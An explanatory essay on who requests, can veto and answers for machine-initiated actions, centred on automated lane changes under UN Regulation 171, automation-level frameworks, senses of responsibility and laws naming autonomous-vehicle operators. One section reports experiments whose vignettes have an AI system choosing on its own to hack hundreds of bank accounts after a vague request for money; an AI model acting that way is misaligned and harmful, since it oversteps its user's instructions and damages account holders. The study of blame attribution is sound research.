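# Who requests, who can veto and who answers when a machine acts in a safety-critical setting

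## Three questions about an action a machine starts

A machine-initiated action is one that a machine decides on and starts without a human order or agreement. Some kinds are decades old, such as an airbag inflating, an implanted defibrillator shocking a heart in a dangerous rhythm, or a ship's defensive gun firing at an incoming missile. Ordinary drivers are now encountering newer kinds. Such actions can injure or kill, so engineers, lawyers and philosophers have tried to define what part the humans nearby still play in them. This is harder than it looks, partly because words like "control" and "responsible" mean different things in different fields.

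In November 2026 Mercedes-Benz announced Proactive Lane Change Assist, a function for motorways. It can start a lane change itself, to pass a slower vehicle or to reach the right lane for an exit (Ashby, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US*). The company says the driver must always be ready to take over. A companion function lets the driver take both hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h. An earlier Mercedes system, described in heise online's *Fully automatic overtaking*, checks the left lane when a slower vehicle is ahead, moves over if the lane is clear, and merges back in front of the vehicle it has passed. The driver gives no voice command or other input to start the manoeuvre.

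Suppose a car like this is following a lorry and starts to move left as a motorcycle comes up fast in that lane. The driver switched the system on twenty minutes ago. She did not ask to overtake, though she might have been able to stop the manoeuvre. Futurium's *Who Is in Control?*, a post on the European Commission's online discussion platform, asks three questions about this manoeuvre: did the human or the system request it, can the human reliably veto it in time, and who is liable if it fails? These are the right questions, except that liability is only one of several ways to answer for a harm.

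### Ten ways to divide a decision

The vocabulary for the first two questions is much older than automated overtaking. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors. Operators worked at a distance, with murky water and delayed signals, so it made sense to give a computer part of the job. It was hard to decide how much to hand over, and the report set out ten ways to divide a decision between the operator and the computer. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, restated the list in the form that later writers usually reproduce.

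| Level | What the computer does | If the human does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Offers no help | No action |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | No action |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | No action |
| 4 | Suggests one option | No action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | No action |
| 6 | Allows the human a limited time to veto, then acts | Action |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | Action |
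| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked | Action |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if the computer so decides | Action |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the human | Action |

There is a break between levels 5 and 6 in what otherwise looks like an even progression. At level 5 the car proposes to overtake and waits for approval. If the driver is turning round to a child in the back seat and doesn't answer, the car stays behind the lorry. When it does overtake, someone has said yes, and that person is plainly the requester, the one whose command, confirmation or activation led to the action.

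At level 6 the same car makes the same proposal and starts a countdown. A driver who agrees and a driver who is looking at the child both do nothing, and nobody could distinguish them from a record of the controls. Silence is therefore poor evidence of consent at level 6, although it worked well as a refusal at level 5. The veto is also useful only if the driver has enough time to use it. At 130 km/h a car covers about 36 metres every second, and the driver has to notice the message, look in the mirror, judge the gap and respond before the countdown ends.

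At level 7, the human learns of the action after the machine has completed it. The human can then only repair any damage or switch the system off to prevent a repeat.

Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, written for the US Air Force, reworked these steps as kinds of authority that a supervisor gives a subordinate. Under "approval", the subordinate cannot proceed until the supervisor accepts a plan. Under "override", the subordinate proceeds unless the supervisor steps in, perhaps after an agreed waiting period. Under "inform", the supervisor is only told about the action. Miller thought "report" might be a better name, since there is little point in telling people about an action midway if they cannot change it. Miller also warned that, under override, nothing guarantees that the supervisor can intervene in time or that the intervention will not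 itself make the system unstable. This warning applies well beyond aircraft. For example, a driver who grabs the wheel halfway through a lane change can be too late and can also destabilize the car. A designer or regulator can grant the authority to step in, but the supervisor also needs enough time and attention to use it.

The overtaking car fits neither level 6 nor level 7 neatly, because the ten levels treat an action as a single event and an overtaking manoeuvre lasts many seconds. Cancelling the manoeuvre during a warning is a veto, which stops an action before it takes effect. Braking or steering once the car is moving across is an override, which displaces the machine's control while it acts. Carmakers have relied on the veto in their arguments. According to *Drivers to be responsible for lane changes made by driver assistance systems*, a piece by the European Transport Safety Council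 (ETSC), a road-safety group, the industry argued that a camera would monitor the driver, who would get a warning and could interrupt the lane change before it took place. ETSC objected that this blurs the line between a driver in control and a vehicle in control. Both descriptions can be true, because the driver keeps the authority to stop the manoeuvre but no longer initiates it.

### What a single scale leaves out

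Besides repeating the ten-level list, Parasuraman and colleagues split a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and let each stage have its own level. The split matters for the question of who asked. A driver who flicks the indicator stalk and lets the car steer chooses the action and leaves the car to carry it out. A driver who taps "yes" to a proposal on the screen has a say in the choice, but the proposal depends on what the car sensed and how it analysed that information. If the sensors missed a motorcycle, the proposal still looks sound, and her approval adds no safety unless she checks the mirror herself, even though this arrangement is level 5 on the list and sounds like firm human control.

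Miller thought even four stages were too coarse, because real tasks contain smaller tasks. Telling an assistant "Get me to LAX on Monday" delegates far more than dictating the airline, the website and the hire car. In Miller's example of an unmanned aircraft sent to photograph a target, the supervisor can insist on approving the take-off, leave the flight to the target entirely to the machine, and accept only recommendations about the photograph. A single level of automation therefore can't usefully describe the whole mission. Similarly, with another new Mercedes system, MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO, the driver delegates a whole route by pressing a button on the steering wheel while the navigation is running, and each lane change is a subtask that nobody ordered individually.

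The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman made a different complaint in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He argued that more automation does not have to mean less human control, as a single line from human control to full automation implies. People who use lifts, cameras and powered wheelchairs rely on a lot of automation and still think of themselves as operating the device. Shneiderman therefore plotted automation and human control on separate axes. Airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers, implantable defibrillators and defensive weapons combine high automation with low human control because there is no time for a person to intervene. Nobody can veto their actions in time, so the human decisions that count are the ones made earlier, in design and testing. Shneiderman also quoted Sheridan's own surprise, in 2000, that the published levels had been "taken more seriously than were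 expected".

The scales have not been good predictors either. Human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to David Kaber's critical review of the field, agreed that models built on stages of human information processing may not describe what operators of complex systems do, and wrote of a "frustrating discrepancy" between prediction and observation. In a comment on the same review, quoted in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, Sheridan doubted that dividing functions between humans and machines could ever become a science.

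Researchers still use single scales, sometimes for a good reason. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a study of how much software developers let AI do alone, deliberately used a five-level scale instead of the four-stage model. At one of its levels, the AI decides and acts while the developer keeps an optional veto. A single scale gives each task one value, which let the researchers compare very different tasks. That is reasonable for a survey, but it would be a bad way to investigate a crash, where the whole dispute may depend on whether the sensing, the choice or the steering went wrong. The ten levels are still a precise way to state who has authority over a particular step at a particular moment, provided somebody first specifies the step.

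### The driving levels grade something else

Carmakers and journalists mostly use another scale, which runs from 0 to 5 and comes from SAE, formerly the American Society of Automotive Engineers. Up to level 2, the human must supervise throughout. A level 2 car may steer and control its speed, but it has only a driver assistance system, and the person in the seat is still the driver. Autocar's *Under the skin* describes level 2 as the last level at which the driver counts as being in control, even with the car steering and both feet off the pedals. From level 3 upwards, the car has an automated driving system. At level 3, it drives itself under set conditions, and the human may stop supervising but must resume control on a takeover request. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) mentions Mercedes-Benz as a carmaker certified to sell such a system, and notes that level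 3 technology needs a driver ready to take control. Nobody needs to be ready to take over at level 4, which is limited to set areas or conditions, or at level 5, which applies everywhere.

The hands-free Mercedes will change lanes, overtake and take off-ramps on its own, DeMattia reported in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*. It is a level 2 car on the SAE scale, which goes up to 5 and grades who has to watch the road. Its manoeuvres rate 6 or 7 out of 10 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, which grades who has the say over an action. Before such systems existed, the person watching the road also decided whether to overtake. UN rules now permit these roles to be separated. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) reported that delegates in January 2026 backed overtaking without the driver's confirmation while the driver stays legally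 responsible.

News reports tend to put all this into one phrase. When German regulators approved MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO, *Mercedes-Benz wins German approval for point-to-point assisted driving* (Ashby, 2026) described it as a level 2 system, "so the driver remains responsible". This wording is normal, and it could mean at least four things.

### Four senses of "responsible"

In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), Porter, Ryan and colleagues separate the three questions. The group, made up of computer scientists, lawyers and a philosopher at the University of York, adapted a scheme by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

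Causal responsibility is the broadest sense of responsibility and implies the least blame. Something is a cause of a crash if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce it. By that test, the car's move to the left, the driver's decision to switch the system on and the lorry's low speed all helped cause the collision with the motorcycle. The lorry driver is therefore a cause of the crash, despite having done nothing wrong.

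Role-responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position, and it exists before anything goes wrong. The driver of a level 2 car has a duty to watch the road from the moment she sets off. Porter and colleagues add that, to be fair, such a duty should be clear, suited to the context, achievable with the abilities and support the person has, and compatible with the person's other duties. As an example of an unachievable duty, they give the expectation that a human will take over an autonomous vehicle instantly.

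Moral responsibility, which means being a fitting target of blame or praise, requires more. Porter and colleagues define it in two steps. A harm is attributable to a person who helped cause it, could practically have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen the result. The person deserves blame if she also fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people owe one another. A driver who was watching a film when her car pulled out meets all these conditions. A driver who was watching the mirror and saw the motorcycle half a second before the impact does not, because she could not practically have chosen otherwise.

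Liability is a legal obligation to pay for harm or face punishment for it. In common-law countries, a claimant alleging negligence must show that the defendant owed the victim a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm was of a kind the duty covers. But under the rule of vicarious liability, a delivery company can owe damages for the carelessness of a driver it employs even if nobody in its offices did anything wrong. Porter and colleagues mention this rule, yet their summary makes a legal duty a necessary condition of liability. That condition fits negligence well but vicarious liability only loosely, because the employer need not have breached any duty of its own.

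The group's fictional example shows most clearly how the senses differ. An operator on shore is steering a crewless cargo ship remotely when she sees that it is on course to hit a crewed vessel. Before she can turn it, the link fails. The ship switches to autonomous operation in heavy rain, with its camera lenses caked in salt. Its software cannot classify the obstacle in time, and several of the other vessel's crew die. The operator's failure to send a steering signal is part of the causal chain, and sending it was her job, but she is not to blame because the link was down. If she could have radioed a warning to the other crew and did not, she may be to blame for that. Porter and colleagues also suppose that a product liability claim succeeds against the ship's manufacturer. They note that a claimant might prefer to sue whoever designed, built or maintained the cameras, since a fault there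 is much easier to prove than one in the software, so who pays can depend as much on what a claimant can prove as on who did wrong.

The ship's software is a cause and has tasks, but on this account it can have no moral duties, because it cannot choose to act otherwise. It can have no legal duties either, because no legal system counts an AI system as a legal person. Any blame must go to people and institutions, but some harms may leave nobody who can fittingly be blamed. Philosophers call this possibility a responsibility gap.

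The driver behind the lorry plainly "remains responsible" in the sense that her role required her to watch the road and step in if she could. Whether she is to blame depends on what she was doing when the car began to move and how many seconds she had to react. Whether she has to pay depends on where the crash happened and whom the motorcyclist sues.

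## Actions the human commands, confirms or only hears about

A carmaker usually needs official approval before it can sell a car that overtakes without being asked. In many countries, the rule for that approval is *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). In a process called type approval, authorities check a model's driver assistance system against the regulation, and the other countries that apply the regulation recognise the result. GlobalAutoRegs (2025), a website that tracks vehicle rules, counted 61 parties applying it.

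### Three conditions for leaving the lane

The regulation defines a manoeuvre as a change of path that takes the car at least partly out of its lane or direction of travel. Under paragraph 5.3.7.2.1.1, the system must not start a manoeuvre while it detects that the driver is disengaged, meaning currently unable to perceive, plan and step in safely. Another condition depends on who requested the manoeuvre.

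| Who asks | UN term | Condition for starting | Category in Regulation 79 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The driver commands it | Driver-initiated | The driver has commanded the system to perform it | C |
| The system proposes it and the driver agrees | Driver-confirmed | The driver has acknowledged the system's intention | D |
| The system starts it | System-initiated | The driver has had sufficient notice to react | E |

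The letters come from UN Regulation 79, the older rule on steering equipment. A category C function performs a single sideways manoeuvre, such as a lane change, when the driver orders it. A category D function can indicate that a lane change is possible, but performs it only after the driver confirms. Once the driver has switched it on, a category E function continuously checks whether a manoeuvre is possible and carries out one after another without further orders or confirmation.

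The two regulations match closely but not exactly. Regulation 171 adds the driver's right to be told about the manoeuvre beforehand, which is not in Regulation 79's definition of category E. Regulation 79 also sets specific requirements for each use, whereas under Regulation 171 the manufacturer describes its own design and the authority assesses it through an audit, track tests and drives on public roads. This may be why the paragraph requires "sufficient" notice without giving a number of seconds.

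"Acknowledged" is an ambiguous word for agreement, since people often acknowledge messages they disagree with. A later paragraph removes the ambiguity by prohibiting the system from starting the manoeuvre unless the driver confirms it.

### The same lane change under each condition

Take the car behind the lorry again, with the motorcycle coming up in the left lane.

Suppose first that the driver decides to pass the lorry and commands a lane change by flicking the indicator stalk. The regulation counts this as her manoeuvre only if the command is explicit and the system did not prompt it. She knows why the car is about to move, because it was her idea, and she has a reason to check the mirror first. If she does nothing, the car stays in its lane. The system can still block the lane change, since it may act only when that is safe and may not start any manoeuvre if it detects a risk of collision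 in the car's path.

If the system proposes the lane change, it must show her at least a visual signal and leave her enough time to answer. The signal lets her know what the car is proposing, though perhaps not what it has detected. The system must also have a justifiable reason for the move, and it must not propose one if its information shows that other road users would have to brake or swerve unreasonably. If she doesn't answer, the car must not change lanes. If she agrees, the system must still check again that the lane is clear and that the reason for moving still exists. If the lorry leaves at an exit just after she agrees, the car has to stay in its lane.

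When the system starts the lane change itself, the driver only receives notice of it. She may know no more than she would have known from a proposal, but now she has to act before the motorcycle draws level if she wants the car to stay in its lane.

What she can still stop depends on how far the car has got. The regulation divides a lane change into steps: the indicator comes on, the car drifts towards the line, the wheels cross it, the car settles in the new lane and the indicator goes off. The lane change manoeuvre itself starts only when the front tyre crosses the far edge of the line. During the indicating and drifting she can keep the car in its lane, which amounts to a veto. Once the wheels are across, she can only reverse a lane change already under way, possibly with the motorcycle beside her. The regulation calls both "driver override", which it defines as any use of the brake, accelerator,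 transmission or steering to intervene. A UNECE amendment to Regulation 79 puts the start slightly earlier, when the tyre touches the near edge of the line. An investigator who wants to know whether a driver reacted "before the lane change" would have to choose between these definitions.

How much one command covers also depends on how a manoeuvre is defined. Several movements count as a single manoeuvre if they follow one another closely and serve one tactical goal, such as a lane change combined with a turn at a junction. Widely separated manoeuvres along a navigation route count separately, so pressing a button to start the route does not count as commanding each lane change on the way. The system has to get the driver's confirmation for each lane change or start it as its own action.

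All three versions depend on the driver not being "detected" as disengaged, a weaker condition than her paying attention. UNECE acknowledges in its introduction to the regulation that monitoring picks up physical signs and cannot directly assess whether the driver is concentrating on driving. In May 2026 the drafters agreed changes, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), that specify a disengagement of more than two seconds and require the manufacturer to describe what the car will do if the driver becomes disengaged halfway through a manoeuvre.

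### What changes with the requester

The clearest difference concerns traffic law. According to the introduction, the system "shall be designed to follow the national traffic rules" when it initiates a manoeuvre. When the driver initiates one, the system only assists her and does not ensure that the manoeuvre is legal.

Suppose the car passes a no-overtaking sign. If the driver commands the lane change anyway, she has chosen to break the rule, and the car may help her do it. If the system proposes the lane change, it "shall aim to" avoid proposing anything the signs forbid, and it "shall not" propose crossing lane markings that the car may not cross. If the system starts the lane change, its maker must have designed it to obey the sign.

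In the UNECE regulation, "shall" marks something the system must always do. "Shall aim to" marks something it may fail to do in some circumstances. "Shall be designed to" covers requirements that are easier for authorities to check by examining the design than by watching the car perform. So a single illegal overtaking manoeuvre would not prove that the maker had broken the regulation. UNECE also accepts that full compliance with traffic rules may not be possible for confirmed and machine-initiated manoeuvres, because the rules vary so much between countries. It considers that the driver's continued involvement compensates for this. A driver abroad may therefore have to catch the car's mistake about a local rule she doesn't know.

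The driver may set a maximum speed herself, and the car must show her a signal whenever it exceeds the limit it has detected. But the system must not let her set a default offset, such as always driving 10 km/h over the limit. When the limit drops below the current maximum speed, the car must slow to the new limit. The regulation therefore lets a driver order a particular breach on a particular road, but it restricts advance consent, meaning agreement given once to a class of actions that the machine will later start by itself. In September 2026, ETSC (2026) argued that the speed offset in Tesla's system breaches the ban on default offsets as well as EU law, and asked the European Commission and member states to reject it.

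Whoever requests the action, the driver must remain engaged and may override at any time, and "in either case, the responsibility remains with the driver". That last statement is in the introduction to Regulation 171 and has less legal force than it seems to, because UNECE writes a few paragraphs later that the regulation is not intended to set requirements for drivers. The regulation sets out what manufacturers must build and what authorities must check. National law determines whether a driver pays a fine or damages. Frank Mütze, ETSC's automation specialist, has said that the human remains "100% legally responsible for every action the vehicle takes". This accurately describes the role the drafters assign to the driver, but Regulation 171 could not create that legal responsibility by itself.

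### Can supervising make someone answerable for a choice?

UNECE argues that responsibility does not transfer "in either case" because the system assists the driver and never replaces her. This works for a commanded lane change, in which she picks the manoeuvre and the system turns the wheel. When the system picks the manoeuvre, it replaces her in one function, deciding whether and when to overtake. The regulation's definitions obscure this by describing tactical functions as the planning and determination of manoeuvres "by the driver" and the system as helping to carry them out. Under these definitions, a lane change she never considered still counts as help with her own plan.

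If the conclusion cannot rest on assistance, it has to rest on supervision. The argument would be that she agreed to supervise, that she gets enough notice to stop a bad manoeuvre, and that a supervisor who could have stopped an action answers for it.

Someone who switches on a system she knows needs watching has agreed to watch it, but she can hardly have agreed to watch for failures that nobody told her about. Under the regulation, manufacturers must provide information about what their systems can and cannot do, though UNECE says that neither the regulation nor the approval authority can guarantee that drivers review and understand that information. UNECE adds that drivers are more likely to trust a better system and supervise it less over time, which is why the regulation requires monitoring and warnings.

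The manufacturer must make sure the driver gets enough notice. It has to design the car so that its actions stay controllable and the driver, given her reaction time, can safely intervene at any moment, even in the middle of a manoeuvre. If the notice was too short for her to do anything useful, it was unfair to rely on her, because the manufacturer had not met this requirement.

The remaining principle, that supervisors answer for what they could have stopped, is sound. In a driving lesson, an instructor with a second brake pedal neither makes nor approves the learner's decision to pull out in front of a bus. If he doesn't brake because he is looking at his phone, people rightly blame him for that failure, but the decision to pull out is still the learner's. If the learner swerves too suddenly for any instructor to react, the instructor isn't to blame. The comparison is imperfect because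 an automated car, unlike a learner, can't bear any of the blame.

If the driver saw the car preparing to move, knew about the motorcycle and had time to stop it but let the manoeuvre run, she is nearly as answerable as if she had tapped "yes". If she was watching but could not have stopped the car, she has carried out her role. Responsibility then "remains" with her only in the sense that some law makes her pay, and that law needs a justification other than her supervision, such as the convenience of giving victims a single insured person to claim against.

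The supervision argument does not apply to a lane change the system makes after the driver stops responding to warnings, perhaps because she has fainted. The system must then bring the car to a safe stop. In cars that can propose or start lane changes, it must also be able to move the car across a motorway towards a slower or emergency lane. It makes this manoeuvre because nobody is supervising the car, so the driver cannot be answerable as the supervisor of the lane change. She may still have caused the emergency, if she drove off knowing that she was ill.

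The drafters' flat rule still has some merit. A driver who believes the car is responsible for the manoeuvres it chooses has one more reason to stop watching, and a duty that covers every manoeuvre is easy to understand. These are good reasons to give her the same role throughout, but they don't show that she deserves the same blame for ordering a dangerous overtaking manoeuvre as for reacting too slowly to one the car began.

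### How machine-initiated manoeuvres entered the regulation

When Regulation 171 took effect on 22 September 2024, its heading for machine-initiated manoeuvres had only the word "Reserved" under it. The drafters had stated the general condition about notice and left the detailed rules for later.

The 01 series of amendments, the first set of changes to UN Regulation 171, covers systems that start manoeuvres themselves, skip "hands-on" requests (prompts for the driver to hold the wheel), or do both, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024). The amendments took effect on 26 September 2025, according to UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 171 de las Naciones Unidas* (2025), the Spanish edition of the regulation. Later that year, Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that BMW had become the first manufacturer in Germany to win approval for a hands-off system under Regulation 171.

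Different versions of a UN regulation can coexist. One amendment to UN R171, passed by 41 votes to none, removed references to system-initiated manoeuvres so that nobody would misread the regulation as allowing them. The removal appears to concern only the original text, because the parallel amendment to the 01 series, as described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2025), only adds guidance on how authorities should share information about incidents. Whether a car may start its own lane change can therefore depend on which version its maker used for approval.

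GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes the 02 series as extending machine-initiated manoeuvres to roads other than motorways, and to periods when the system is not asking for hands on the wheel. ETSC wrote in January 2026 that the car may start manoeuvres with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways, and with her hands on it everywhere else, including in towns.

The UN's vehicle-rules forum, WP.29, adopted the 02 series of amendments in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. The amendments should take effect in January 2027. A six-month period must pass after the UN notifies countries of an amendment, and changes that the forum adopted in March 2026 were provisionally due to take effect on 2 October, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) also gives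 January as the date for the separate regulation on automated driving systems, which the forum adopted at the same session. The 01 series is therefore still the newest version in force in early December 2026.

The rule restricting hands-off driving to motorways has already begun to loosen. In May 2026 the drafters added "highway-like roads", which have at least two lanes, a speed limit of 80 km/h or more, a physical barrier between the two directions, and no level crossings, pedestrian crossings or same-level junctions. Drivers could take their hands off the wheel there at up to 130 km/h, and the system would have to prompt them to put their hands back at least seven seconds before such a road ends. China's expert said the concept did not fit his country's road classification, and Norway's asked what safety benefit it would bring, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report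 to GRVA*. France's expert said the concept was meant for the 02 series only. The working party nevertheless put it into a supplement to the 01 series too and sent that to a vote in November.

### Objections from Norway, China and ETSC

The main dispute took place in January 2026, when the same working party considered the 02 series. China's representative asked why the regulation changed so often, whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and whether the drafters had carried out evaluations or surveys before amending it again. Norway's representative asked something similar. The chair of the drafting task force, from Russia, answered that the work proceeded in phases, and that each new series added uses and was not meant to repair safety deficiencies in the previous one.

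This explains the frequency but does not answer the request for evidence. If each series permits something new, there is more reason to check how drivers coped with the last one. A paper listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 171* shows that the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the UK had jointly requested experience from systems already on the road a year earlier. In January the working party's chair said that the regulation was expected to improve safety and that safety data from any delegation would be welcome. The working party adopted the draft at that session.

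Norway's second objection was that more hands-off driving and more machine-initiated manoeuvres could bring driver assistance "too close" to automated driving, though its representative welcomed the stricter driver monitoring. The drafters' answer is a clear legal boundary in the regulation, under which only an automated driving system may let the driver disengage. Norway worries that a driver who neither steers nor decides when to overtake will find it hard to feel the difference. The duties on manufacturers are converging as well, since the 02 series and the new automated-driving rules both call for organised safety management and monitoring of cars in use. The driver's responsibility is the main remaining difference between the two kinds of system.

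ETSC has opposed the change since the drafting stage. In *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes*, Mütze (2024) objected that a driver would be responsible for a collision even though she had not made the manoeuvre, and argued for a prohibition. In 2026 ETSC added that people become less attentive as systems improve, and that a camera can confirm where a driver is looking but not what she is thinking about. UNECE concedes both points in its introduction. The two bodies disagree on whether warnings, monitoring and incident reports are an adequate remedy. ETSC thinks they are not, and wants an EU road safety agency that would investigate crashes independently. It says Europe is currently "driving blind" compared with the United States, where manufacturers must report such crashes to a federal regulator.

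Tesla dropped the name Full Self-Driving for its assisted driving system in Europe after the German transport minister called it "misleading" (Salisbury, *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe*, 2026). In its introduction to Regulation 171, UNECE advises against marketing terms that national authorities have judged misleading. Finland approved the system in November (Euronews, *Finland approves Tesla assisted driving ahead of EU vote*, 2026), and France has said it will vote in favour at EU level (Emirates 24|7, *France to support authorisation of Tesla's assisted driving technology at EU level*, 2026). The vote could come on 15 December (ETSC, *Q&A*, 2026). ETSC warned that EU approval could allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads, where even the 02 series requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel (*Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety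 cliff edge*, 2026).

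## Whether starting the system makes a person answerable for what it does next

The driver behind the lorry switched the system on twenty minutes before the lane change, knowing that it overtakes by itself. She did not order the lane change, and she may have had no time to stop it. On one view she is still answerable, because by switching the system on she requested everything the car went on to do, and it hardly matters whether she could have vetoed the part that went wrong.

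This view has four premises. The collision would not have happened if she had not pressed the button. She was free to leave the system off. She knew that it would act by itself and that such systems sometimes make mistakes. And nobody who could take over the responsibility made a decision after she pressed the button and before the collision, since a machine cannot be responsible for anything.

### A factory with one button

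Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, defends the view with a thought experiment about a fully automated car factory. A person presses a button to start each production cycle, and the robots then do everything from assembly to quality control. They cannot stop until they have finished the car or failed to.

In a normal cycle, the robots build the car in the blueprint. Calderonio holds the person who pressed the button responsible for the car, because it would not exist if they hadn't pressed it. In another cycle, the robots find that a part is missing. They make a substitute out of other parts instead of halting, and the finished car works but differs significantly from the design.

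In the normal cycle, all four premises hold, but they leave out that the person knew what car the factory would produce and wanted it. Pressing the button ordered that car, much as flicking the indicator stalk orders a lane change. When the robots redesign the car, the person has still caused the result and was still free not to press, but didn't know what the result would be. Calderonio accepts that full responsibility "may be too much" here if the car is faulty or somebody gets hurt, because the person could neither foresee nor control the redesign.

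Yet Calderonio concludes that whoever presses the button "assumes full responsibility for the system's output". The argument for this uses another example, borrowed from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, in which a commander activates an autonomous weapon and it kills the wrong person. Calderonio argues that the commander had control, because they could have left the weapon off, and foresight, because anyone who activates such a weapon knows it may make errors.

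That is very little foresight, since anybody can predict that a machine may make some error. If it were enough, the person in the factory would have foreseen the redesign too, and there would have been nothing to concede. A person can be blamed for starting a machine only if she has some idea of what might go wrong and how likely it is, because otherwise she has nothing to weigh against the benefit. A commander who activates a weapon near a hospital in heavy rain, having read that it mistakes ambulances for army lorries in such weather, has that knowledge, but a factory worker whose manual says that the robots halt when a part is missing lacks it.

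The control is limited too. The person in the factory can decide whether a production cycle runs, but cannot make the robots stick to the blueprint. That is still enough control for blame when the process is too dangerous to start at all. Someone who lights a bonfire in a dry forest on a windy day is answerable for the village that burns down, even though she could not control the wind. But if she lights the same fire on a wet beach and sets off an old artillery shell buried in the sand, she is not answerable for the explosion, even though she acted freely and it would not have happened without her fire.

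On the last premise, Calderonio distinguishes activating a machine from delegating to a person. A person who accepts a task normally takes on responsibility for it. A machine cannot refuse, so when it adapts it is only executing an order, and no responsibility passes to it. This seems right about the machine but ignores the designer. Calderonio says that if a machine is programmed to refuse orders at random, the will behind a refusal belongs to the programmer. By the same reasoning, the will behind the redesigned car belongs at least partly to whoever programmed the robots to carry on without a part. Calderonio calls pressing the button the "last relevant will" before the harm. Being last is a weak reason to bear all the responsibility, especially if the designer knew that the robots improvise and the person at the button did not.

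Starting the system makes the driver answerable in a narrower sense. She counts as a requester, since the word covers people who only activate a system, and she answers for switching it on where and when she did, given what she knew or should have known. If the carmaker warned in the manual that the sensors miss motorcycles at dusk and she switched the system on at dusk, she is at fault even if nobody could have reacted in time once the car began to move. If the carmaker gave her no such warning, pressing the button adds very little to her duties as a supervisor.

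### Whom people blame when the machine picks the means

The two factory cycles differ in who decided how to reach the goal. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied who made that decision in experiments on British and American adults recruited online. Participants read about an AI system that hacked hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank after a conversation with a user called Henry Brown. They then rated how much Brown and the AI had each caused the losses and how much each was to blame, on a scale from 0 to 100.

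One experiment split about 160 people into three groups, each with its own version of the story. The mean ratings were as follows.

| Brown's part in the story | Brown as cause | AI as cause | Blame for Brown | Blame for AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Told the AI to make money by breaking into accounts | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Told the AI to make money quickly; the AI chose hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
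| Only mentioned wanting campaign funds; the AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

Participants saw either Brown or the AI as the main cause, depending on which had chosen the means. The last two rows are the most useful comparison for the start-button argument. If people thought that starting a process made someone answerable for all of it, Brown should have scored much higher for giving a harmless order than for chatting about his plans, but the causal ratings did not differ significantly. Participants still gave him about 50 points out of 100 for blame in both cases.

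People also judged humans more harshly than machines in the same role. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles: the AI gave the instructions and a person did the hacking. When the AI asked only for money and the person chose to hack, the person scored over 90 as a cause and the AI under 30. Even when the AI ordered the hacking itself, the person who obeyed scored in the low 80s and the AI in the mid-50s.

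A further experiment added a company that had developed the AI and skipped the security tests. Participants rated the developer as about as much a cause as the AI, and Brown's ratings fell. This suggests that people do trace the outcome back past the person who started the system to its designer. But the ratings also depended on how the story described the AI. When it described the AI as two components, a language model that planned and a tool that acted, Brown's score as a cause dropped from 51 to 25, although his request was the same. Judgements that depend this much on wording are useful for predicting how a jury might react, but much less useful for working out who is actually answerable.

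The vignettes concern bank hacking, not physical safety. The AI in them breaks the law on purpose, whereas a car that pulls out in front of a motorcycle has usually made a mistake. Brown also had no duty to watch a road.

### Laws that look for whoever switched it on

Traffic law requires a driver, and a self-driving car does not obviously have one. Some American states assigned that role to the person who started the system. The Nevada Legislature's *Adopted Regulation R084-11*, an early rule, made the person who engages an autonomous vehicle its operator, whether or not that person is in the car. The Florida Statutes' *Autonomous vehicles; operation* (2016) contained the same rule. The Georgia legislature's *SB 219* (2017) went further and treated as an operator anyone who "causes a fully autonomous vehicle to move or travel" with the system engaged. A rival Georgia bill would have named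 the manufacturer instead, according to Robohub's *Georgia and Virginia legislation for automated driving and delivery robots* (2017).

Florida gave up the activation rule in 2019. Under the Florida Statutes' *Autonomous vehicles; operation; compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws; testing* (2024), the automated driving system "shall be deemed to be the operator" while it is engaged, and the 2025 edition keeps the same wording. This avoids treating a person as the driver of a car she isn't driving. But software cannot pay a fine or damages, so other provisions have to identify someone who can. For driverless ride services, the Florida Statutes' *Autonomous vehicles; insurance requirements* (2024) let the car's owner, the ride network or both carry the insurance.

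Section 38750 of the California Vehicle Code defines the operator of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, the person who "causes the autonomous technology to engage". The definition covers only cars at SAE levels 3 to 5. The woman behind the lorry has a level 2 car, so she counts as an ordinary driver.

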